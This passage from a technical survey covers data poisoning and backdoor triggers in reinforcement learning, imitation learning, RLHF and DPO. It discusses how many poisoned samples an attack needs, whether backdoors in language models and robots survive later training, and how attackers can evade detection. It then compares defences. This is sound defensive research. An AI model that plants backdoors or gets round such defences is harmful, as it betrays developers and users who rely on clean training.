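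This is roughly what one would expect if no honest example contains the trigger, because extra clean data then doesn't contradict the malicious data about what to do when the trigger appears. If an attack uses no trigger, honest and malicious data do contradict each other, so the malicious share of the data should matter much more.

The attack's success may depend on how many training updates include the trigger. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

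Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion for RLHF, that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Running PPO twice over a dataset with 3% poisoned comparisons showed the policy about 2,550 triggered prompts, while running it once at 5% showed about 2,130, yet the second attack was stronger. But the datasets were the same size, so the higher share also meant more distinct poisoned examples. The reward model was also more thoroughly corrupted at 5%. Separating the effects of share and number would require keeping the poisoned comparisons fixed and adding clean ones.

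The BC and RL papers discussed here don't include such a test either. The Car Racing experiments varied the poisoned share of a single dataset. In RL, even a small share can be many steps, since 0.1% of ten million steps is 10,000. SleeperNets poisons less as training goes on because it stops whenever the trigger already works every time, and its final poisoning rate on the game Breakout was 0.001%. This suggests that a backdoor needs little further poisoning once it has been learned.

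### Does a trigger survive the next stage of training?

Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so further training on them does not directly penalise the backdoor. It may still weaken the backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread through training, but the researchers compared only three such arrangements and drew no general rule from them.

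Chat models also go through safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive it, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one set of 2024 experiments, triggers that made models produce gibberish were planted during pretraining and survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but these had not been planted during pretraining.

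A backdoor in an RLHF reward model has to pass from that model into the policy, and in this setting the attacker needed ten times as much poisoned data. A backdoor in a pretrained network only has to avoid being overwritten, which is probably easier.

For robots, the usual next stage is fine-tuning a general vision-language-action model on a new task. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) designs backdoors to survive this fine-tuning. If they do, one compromised public model could affect every robot built from it. Daze's move from the simulator to real robots did not change the weights, but it is still impressive because the trigger had to work through a real camera.

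### Detection and removal

Checking that rewards lie in their normal range stops the cruder RL attacks. It fails against Q-Incept, whose rewards stay within that range, and against Daze, which does not alter the reward function. The check has no counterpart in behavioural cloning, which has no rewards.

Two other RL defences, BIRD and state sanitisation, detect or remove triggers in the policy's observations at deployment, so it should not matter how the attacker planted the backdoor. But Rathbun and colleagues report that an attacker can design triggers to evade them. Both also need clean data for comparison, which is a problem if the simulator is malicious. Observations from the real robot might work instead, if they are similar enough to the simulated ones. For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code engineers can inspect. They admit that inspection could miss a backdoor,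 because simulators often vary the scenery and disturb the robot's actions for legitimate reasons, and an attacker could hide the backdoor among those variations.

Filtering harmful prompts out of an RLHF dataset would remove the examples that teach the model to refuse. Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could write the prompt and another rank the responses. An attacker would then need to control both, or hope the second person overlooks the odd trigger word at the end of the prompt. The Car Racing paper leaves detection and removal to future work.

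Defences against small perturbations offer little help. The red square covers only 9 of 9,216 pixels, but it changes them completely, so the altered observation lies far outside the set that a smoothness penalty protects.

None of these papers tests a detection or removal method in more than one family. Methods that examine only the finished policy are the best candidates for transfer. For example, an engineer could search for a small patch that makes a policy take the same action in almost every state, and the search would be the same whether a driving policy was trained by behavioural cloning or RL. The search could also raise false alarms, because universal perturbations like those of Kalra and colleagues can ruin a policy that nobody has poisoned. A detector would therefore have to distinguish planted triggers from weaknesses left by ordinary training.

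## Defences against corrupted training data

Engineers who suspect poisoning seldom know which rewards, demonstrations or labels are false, so most of the defences below try to learn a good policy from a dataset that still contains bad items. Some limit the influence of any one item on the policy. Others correct for an expected error rate, plan for the worst plausible case, or prove that a given number of bad items cannot change a decision.

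### Medians instead of averages

An attacker can move an average as far as they like with one sufficiently extreme value. The median-of-means estimator resists this by dividing the data at random into small batches, averaging each batch, and taking the median of those averages. In the earlier example, 5 malicious drives out of 100 raised the average number of hard-braking episodes from 2 to 3. With 20 batches of 5 drives, the attacker can spoil at most 5 batches, so the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted batches' averages, near 2.

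Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, apply the same idea to the loss in behavioural cloning. They compare the policy $\pi$ with a rival $\pi'$:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\;\underset{j}{\mathrm{median}}\left[\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\right],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the actions in batch $j$. The best policy is the one whose strongest rival beats it by the least on the median batch. If a share $\delta$ of the recorded steps is false, each batch may contain at most $1/(3\delta)$ steps. There are then at least three batches for every false step, so the attacker can spoil no more than a third of them.

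On the simulated robot Hopper, the return of ordinary BC dropped drastically as the corrupted share rose to 20%. The median version's return barely changed and stayed close to what BC achieved with clean demonstrations. At 20%, the rule allows only one step per batch, since $1/(3\times0.2)\approx1.7$. When the corrupted share is above a third, no batch size satisfies the rule, although the paper's definition of corruption allows any share below half.

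Liu and colleagues also bound the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Part of the bound shrinks with more data, but the rest stays roughly proportional to $\delta$. Even without a defence, an ideal clone that treats each state separately has a similar bound of $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which follows from the earlier formula for the attacker's weight in each state.

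The median should therefore help most when a false record can have a very large loss or affect many states at once. This can happen in Hopper because its actions are continuous, so one extreme action can shift an average a long way.

A median can also leave out rare situations. If 5.9% of the recorded steps in the earlier grid are on the bridge and each batch has three steps, only about one batch in six includes the bridge. Two policies that differ only on the bridge have the same loss on all the other batches, so the median difference is zero. The objective therefore does not distinguish crossing the bridge from driving into the ditch, though a neural network might still generalise sensibly from other states.

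An engineer could also use median-of-means for the feature averages in maximum-entropy IRL, as in the hard-braking example. It would handle extreme demonstrations well but moderate ones badly. In the earlier attack that raised bridge use from 45% to 50.5%, 10% of the drives were malicious, so a batch can hold at most three drives and its average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In a large dataset, the attack moves the median batch average from 1/3 to 2/3, a shift of 33 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary mean.

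### Weighting and repairing demonstrations

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1. Their learner matches the demonstrators' average features, as maximum-entropy IRL does. But it takes the states from the recordings, so it needs no simulator. It solves

$$\min_{w}\max_{\pi}\;H_w(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_d w_d=M,$$

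where $H_w(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy in the weighted recordings, $\pi$ must match their average features, and $M$ is the number of demonstrations the engineer trusts.

Suppose two demonstrations turn right at a junction, a third turns left, and $M=2$. If the features allow a separate fit at the junction, keeping the two right turns gives an entropy of zero, and keeping one of each gives $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the algorithm drops the left turn. It would do the same if the left turn came from an honest driver and both right turns came from attackers.

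In a five-by-five grid, the method gave zero weight to an adversarial demonstration alongside two correct ones, but the learned policy's accuracy was 83%, compared with 100% for the correct demonstrations alone. This is puzzling, since a demonstration with zero weight should have no effect. The method could identify random demonstrations even when they were in the majority, because random actions raise the entropy, but consistent malicious demonstrations cannot be detected this way.

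On two standard control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, adding adversarial demonstrations did not reduce the method's performance until they outnumbered the correct ones. Hussein and colleagues also trained ordinary BC and two IRL methods on the corrupted data, in one of the few experiments to give BC and IRL the same poisoned demonstrations. These undefended methods all got worse as adversarial demonstrations were added, and once these were the majority, every method behaved almost at random.

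Discarding a whole demonstration wastes any good parts it contains. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) splits each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with trusted demonstrations. A classifier accepts or rejects the part based on how often the two visit the same states and take the same actions, and on the distance between their paths. The algorithm then trains a separate policy for each stage of the task and switches between them as the task proceeds.

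An unusual part of a trajectory may show a new and better way to do something, so the algorithm accepts a rejected part if its reward was nearly as high as a trusted part's. The defence therefore needs rewards and some trajectories that are guaranteed to be clean, which ordinary BC doesn't have.

If an attacker alters 30% of the actions in 90% of the trajectories, discarding every altered trajectory leaves only 10% of the data. Discarding just the altered parts could leave up to 73%.

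In the game LunarLander, Dasgupta found that undefended imitation suffered little when an attacker altered 30% of the trajectories, but median reward fell by 200% to 400% when the attacker altered 60% or 90%. Dasgupta reports that repair prevented this kind of damage. However, the attacker edited the trajectories only after they were recorded, so the unedited parts remained good demonstrations. If a malicious driver takes a wrong turn while recording a demonstration, everything that comes later changes too.

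### Trimming preference pairs by their possible impact

A preference label has no parts to repair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead remove the comparisons with which an attacker could do the most damage. They rely on the fixed gradient shift behind their own label-flip attack. If $v_i$ now stands for the difference in features between the two responses, without the factor $\beta$, the score of a comparison is the length of that shift,

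$$s_i=\beta\|v_i\|_2.$$

Flipping the label reverses $v_i$ but does not change its length, so the defender can calculate every score from poisoned data but cannot tell from a score whether the label was flipped. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, whether or not their labels were flipped, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the defender expects.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives those $K$ lower weights. In the main experiment, the weight rose gradually from 0.09 for the top-ranked comparison to about 1 at rank $K$.

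Let $F$ be the DPO loss on clean data, $G$ the set of comparisons that Trim-K keeps, and $A$ the set of flipped ones. $F_G$ is the loss on $G$ with clean labels, and $\tilde F_G$ is the loss on $G$ with the labels the defender actually has. The error in the gradient then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla\tilde F_G-\nabla F=\underbrace{\nabla F_G-\nabla F}_{\text{bias from the defence}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in A\cap G}\beta v_i}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

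The defence creates the first part by discarding honest data. The second comes from flips that Trim-K missed. With $N$ comparisons, and scores ranked from $s_{(1)}$ downwards, the length of the whole error is at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

This holds for every set of at most $K$ flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows about the defence. But ordinary DPO has a smaller limit on its error, because its only error comes from the attack. That error is at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which already appears in the expression for Trim-K. For example, with ten comparisons, two with a score of 2 and eight with 0.5, and $K=2$, the limit is 0.4 for ordinary DPO and 0.625 for Trim-K. The true bias from trimming may be much smaller than its limit, so Trim-K can still have less error in practice, but this formula is not a reason to prefer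 it.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, each with 384 features. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels. The table gives the KL divergence from a DPO policy trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, though a policy close to the clean one can still give poor answers. The "penalty" rows add a small quadratic penalty on the distance from the reference policy.

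| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K does best when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, which is the more realistic threat, Trim-K without the penalty is worse than no defence. It removed 42% of the flipped comparisons but also 27,768 unflipped ones, so the flipped share of the data fell only from 30% to about 25%.

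The penalty provides most of the protection against the targeted attack, possibly by limiting what the policy learns. In weight space, the attacker's target lay 40.3 units from the clean policy, with the reference policy exactly halfway between them. Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 units from the clean policy, compared with about 20.2 for the untrained reference, so by this measure not training at all would have been slightly better. Measuring the reference policy's KL divergence would show whether its behaviour is also closer to the clean policy's.

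The defender also has to choose $K$. In a smaller test on three datasets with a 20% attack, Yang and colleagues picked the value that brought each defence closest to a clean policy on held-out prompts, but a real defender would have no clean policy to compare against. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to trim nothing.

All the guarantees assume log-linear policies. In a neural network, the scores change during training, so the ranking can go out of date. A test with a very small network gave a similar pattern: 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the result for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106.

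### Correcting for a known error rate

If the flips are random and the defender knows how common they are, there is no need to find or remove them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a corrected loss for this case in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Let $z$ be the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ the usual DPO loss. A flipped label turns $\ell(z)$ into $\ell(-z)$. If each label has a probability $\eta$ of being flipped, the defender wants a new loss $g$ whose average over the flips equals the clean loss:

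$$(1-\eta)\,g(z)+\eta\,g(-z)=\ell(z).$$

The same must hold with $z$ and $-z$ exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

$$g(z)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(z)-\eta\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\eta}.$$

Suppose $\eta=0.2$ and $z=1$. The ordinary losses are $\ell(1)=0.313$ and $\ell(-1)=1.313$, and the corrected losses are $g(1)=-0.020$ and $g(-1)=1.647$. The average corrected loss over random flips is $0.8\times(-0.020)+0.2\times1.647=0.313$, which equals $\ell(1)$.

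The correction also has a simple interpretation in terms of vote shares. When a share $q$ of the recorded labels favours a response, it fits the policy as though the share were

$$\tfrac12+\frac{q-\tfrac12}{1-2\eta}.$$

In the earlier example with 20% random flips, the correction restores the safe response's share from 74% to the original 90%. The same correction works for RLHF reward models because they use the same logistic loss.

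The derivation assumes that every comparison has the same chance of being flipped, and an attacker who chooses the flips can violate that assumption. Suppose the attacker concentrates the flips on the 20 comparisons that involve a dangerous response, until 55% of their labels favour it. If the defender assumes a flip rate of 30%, the correction multiplies that share's distance from 50% by 2.5, so training fits a share of 62.5%. If the attacker has pushed the share to 90%, the corrected share is 150%. No finite reward gap can fit that, so training keeps widening the gap in the attacker's favour.

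With 30% random flips, Yang and colleagues found that noise-corrected DPO ended at a KL divergence of 0.010 from the clean policy, about a quarter of ordinary DPO's. Under the targeted attack it ended at 1.079, nearly four times ordinary DPO's 0.289. Both tests used the same learner, data and number of flips, so a defence against random errors may not transfer even to deliberate errors of the same kind.

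### Planning for the worst reward

In RL, a defender can use the attacker's own economy against them. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead by a margin $m$, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. They consider every true reward function $R$ that such an attack would have turned into $\hat R$, and choose the policy with the best guaranteed return:

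$$\max_\pi\min_{R}\;G(\pi,R)\quad\text{such that the attack turns }R\text{ into }\hat R.$$

Because the smallest attack makes no unnecessary changes, any neighbour of the target policy that it had to overcome ends up exactly $m$ behind the target. A neighbour further behind gives the defender no reason to suspect interference.

In the earlier one-step example, the attacker used a margin of 0.1 and changed the rewards for the motorway and the side road from 1.0 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.85. The defender sees the side road ahead by exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards are $0.75+a$ and $0.85-a$ for some unknown $a\ge0$. A policy that takes the motorway with probability $p$ then earns

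$$0.85-0.1p+a(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is below one half, a large $a$ makes this arbitrarily low. If $p$ is at least one half, the worst case is $a=0$, and the best choice is $p=\tfrac12$. The defender therefore tosses a fair coin, which guarantees a reward of 0.80. The true value of $a$ here is 0.25, and the coin toss earns exactly 0.80. The undefended car takes the side road and earns 0.60.

In a four-state chain, the defence raised the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, where the best policy scores 0.34. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. The defended policy can still do worse than the attacker's target policy in some environments, because guarding against the worst case does not guarantee a good score in the actual case.

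The defender doesn't know the attacker's margin $m$ and has to set an upper limit on it. If the attacker's margin exceeds that limit, the defence does nothing and the learner adopts the target policy. In the road example, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the attack 40% larger, which the attacker may accept. An attacker could also give each neighbour a slightly different margin. The defender would then miss most of the changes, because it looks only for neighbours tied at the smallest margin. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also obscures these ties, and it noticeably weakened the defence in tests.

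WDPO applies a related idea to DPO, but considers bad datasets instead of bad rewards. It minimises the loss on the least favourable data distribution near the recorded one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, at 0.103. Its divergence on clean data was 0.096, so the attack hardly changed it. In a log-linear policy, WDPO amounts to a penalty on the distance from the reference policy, and it too may resist the attack mainly by learning less.

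### Building robust RLHF from robust reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues had applied pessimism from offline RL to preference learning, but their proofs did not allow for tampering. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) provide proofs that cover it in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their attacker can inspect the dataset and then change both the labels and the trajectory features in any share $\delta$ of the comparisons.

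In the simplest version, the defender splits the data at random into three parts. The first is for estimating how the features vary, which helps to remove trajectories with extreme features from the second. The defender then fits a reward model to the second part, using only the comparisons that fit best:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\delta)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_w(\text{label}_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons remaining in the second part, and $S$ is the subset the defender keeps. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best-fitting comparisons and refitting the weights until the fit stops improving. Unlike Trim-K, which discards comparisons that could have a large effect, this method discards those with surprising labels.

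Finally, the defender uses the fitted model to assign rewards to the third part of the data, then runs an offline RL algorithm whose guarantee holds when an attacker has altered a small share of the records, as in this part. The only new problem is the fitting error in the rewards, which Mandal and colleagues bound and add to the RL algorithm's own error.

This is a proven case of defence transfer. The RL algorithm works unchanged inside RLHF, and its guarantee still holds because RLHF meets its assumptions. The other versions build a set of plausible reward models and plan for the worst of them, calling the RL algorithm repeatedly. One of these versions needs a new robust RL algorithm that also returns gradient information. The argument does not extend to DPO or behavioural cloning because they have no RL step.

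The conditions are demanding. Rewards and transitions must be linear in known features, the judges must follow a model such as Bradley-Terry, and the defender must know $\delta$. The data must also cover enough of the environment, and the guarantee depends on how well they do so:

| Coverage of the data | Lost return grows roughly as | With $\delta=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction of feature space | $\delta$ | 0.01 |
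| Directions the best policy needs, first method | $\delta^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |
| Directions the best policy needs, second method and a different coverage condition | $\delta^{1/2}$ | 0.10 |

These figures omit potentially large factors that depend on the length of the task and the number of features. With 10 steps, 10 features and 1% corruption, the last bound is about 316 even if its remaining constants equal 1. No two policies in such a problem can differ by more than about 63, so the bound is uninformative unless corruption is below roughly 0.04%. The $\delta^{1/4}$ method would also call the RL algorithm about three trillion times, again ignoring constants.

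Coverage matters most against a concentrated attack. In the earlier example, only 20 of 1,000 comparisons involved danger, and 16 flips left 2 of them in favour of the safe response. Trimming by fit is likely to discard those two uncorrupted labels, because they now look like the errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because the first bound divides $\delta$ by a measure of coverage. That measure is at most 0.02 here, so 1.6% corruption already gives a ratio of 0.8 before any other factors.

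*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) takes up the same problem for several agents.

### Certificates from voting

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular decision. *COPA* (2022) offers certificates against poisoning for offline RL. Voting is one standard way to get such a certificate, and the basic argument does not depend on the learning method.

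Suppose a company divides its drivers into 50 fixed groups, trains a separate policy on each group's recordings, and has the car take the action with the most votes. In some state, 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to turn. A malicious driver can corrupt only one group's recordings, and so change only one vote. Ten changed votes would produce a tie, so the car will still brake if there are at most nine malicious drivers, however many false recordings each uploads. If the environment has no randomness and every decision on a drive has at least this margin, nine malicious drivers cannot change the drive.

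The argument applies to policies trained with RL, behavioural cloning, IRL or preference training. It also covers hidden triggers, provided the honest policies agree when the trigger is present. But it only certifies that a decision will stay the same, so the decision may still be wrong.

For preference data, how well voting among models trained on separate groups of data works depends on how the comparisons are grouped. Rando and Tramèr needed about 212 poisoned comparisons out of some 42,500 to corrupt a reward model. If each fell in a different group, the defence would need at least 425 groups of about 100 comparisons, even if all the models trained on clean groups voted the same way. Grouping by annotator is much more practical. If one annotator wrote all 212, they would affect only one vote. Running dozens of chat models for every answer would still be expensive, though a company could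 restrict the voting to the reward model.

Yang and colleagues' bound for Trim-K can also serve as a certificate, because it limits how far the final policy can move from the clean one, and the defender can calculate it from poisoned data. The limit comes from dividing the bound on the gradient error by the loss's curvature in its flattest direction. If every score is 1, $\beta=1$, there are 384 features and the attacker flips 30% of the labels, the error bound is about 1.03 and the curvature is at most 0.00065. The guaranteed limit on the KL divergence is then above one million. All the divergences that Yang and colleagues measured for Trim-K were below 0.4.

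### Costs without an attack

Most defenders will never learn whether anyone attacked them, so they need to know how much harm a defence does on clean data. The harm often comes from guessing the attack budget wrongly. When Yang and colleagues ran Trim-K on clean data but configured it for 30% flips, the policy moved 0.018 from ordinary DPO. With Soft-Trim-K it moved 0.007. The quadratic penalty moved it further, by 0.069, even when correctly configured for no flips. On all three datasets in their smaller test, 5% targeted flips did less harm to ordinary DPO than the penalty did.

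Noise correction does no harm to clean data if the defender sets $\eta$, the assumed flip rate, to zero. If the defender assumes 30% of labels are flipped and none are, the correction treats a real preference of 60% as 75%, and one of 90% as 150%. Trimming by fit can also exaggerate preferences, because honest judges disagree. If 10% of them prefer the less popular response, discarding the worst-fitting 10% of the labels makes the rest unanimous. Splitting the data three ways also leaves less data for each stage.

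The worst-case defence for RL loses no reward if the best policy leads its neighbours by more than the margin the defender suspects. Otherwise, it may give up a policy that is truly the best. If the motorway and side road were truly worth 0.75 and 0.85, choosing between them by coin toss would lose an average of 0.05 per drive.

Hussein and colleagues' method performed about as well as ordinary BC when all the demonstrations were correct. Median-of-means computes the loss on every batch before each update, but Liu and colleagues describe its running time as comparable to BC's. Voting probably harms a cloned policy's performance the most, because with 50 groups each policy learns from a fiftieth of the data, and a clone trained on little data is especially prone to compounding errors.

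The table shows what supports each principle in each family. "Proposed" marks an idea with neither a proof nor a test in the works discussed here, and a dash means that none of those works covers the combination.

| Principle | RL | BC | IRL | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or remove influential data | Proven for linear problems | Proven and measured | Proposed | Proven for linear problems | Proven for log-linear policies; measured, with mixed results |
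| Correct for a known error rate | – | – | – | Proven for random flips | Proven for random flips; measured to fail against chosen ones |
| Plan for the worst case | Proven and measured in small environments | Not applicable without a reward | Proven only for untampered data | Proven for linear problems | Measured |
| Certify decisions by voting | Proven | Proven for single decisions, by the general argument | Proven for single decisions, by the general argument | Proven for single decisions, by the general argument | Proven for single decisions, by the general argument |
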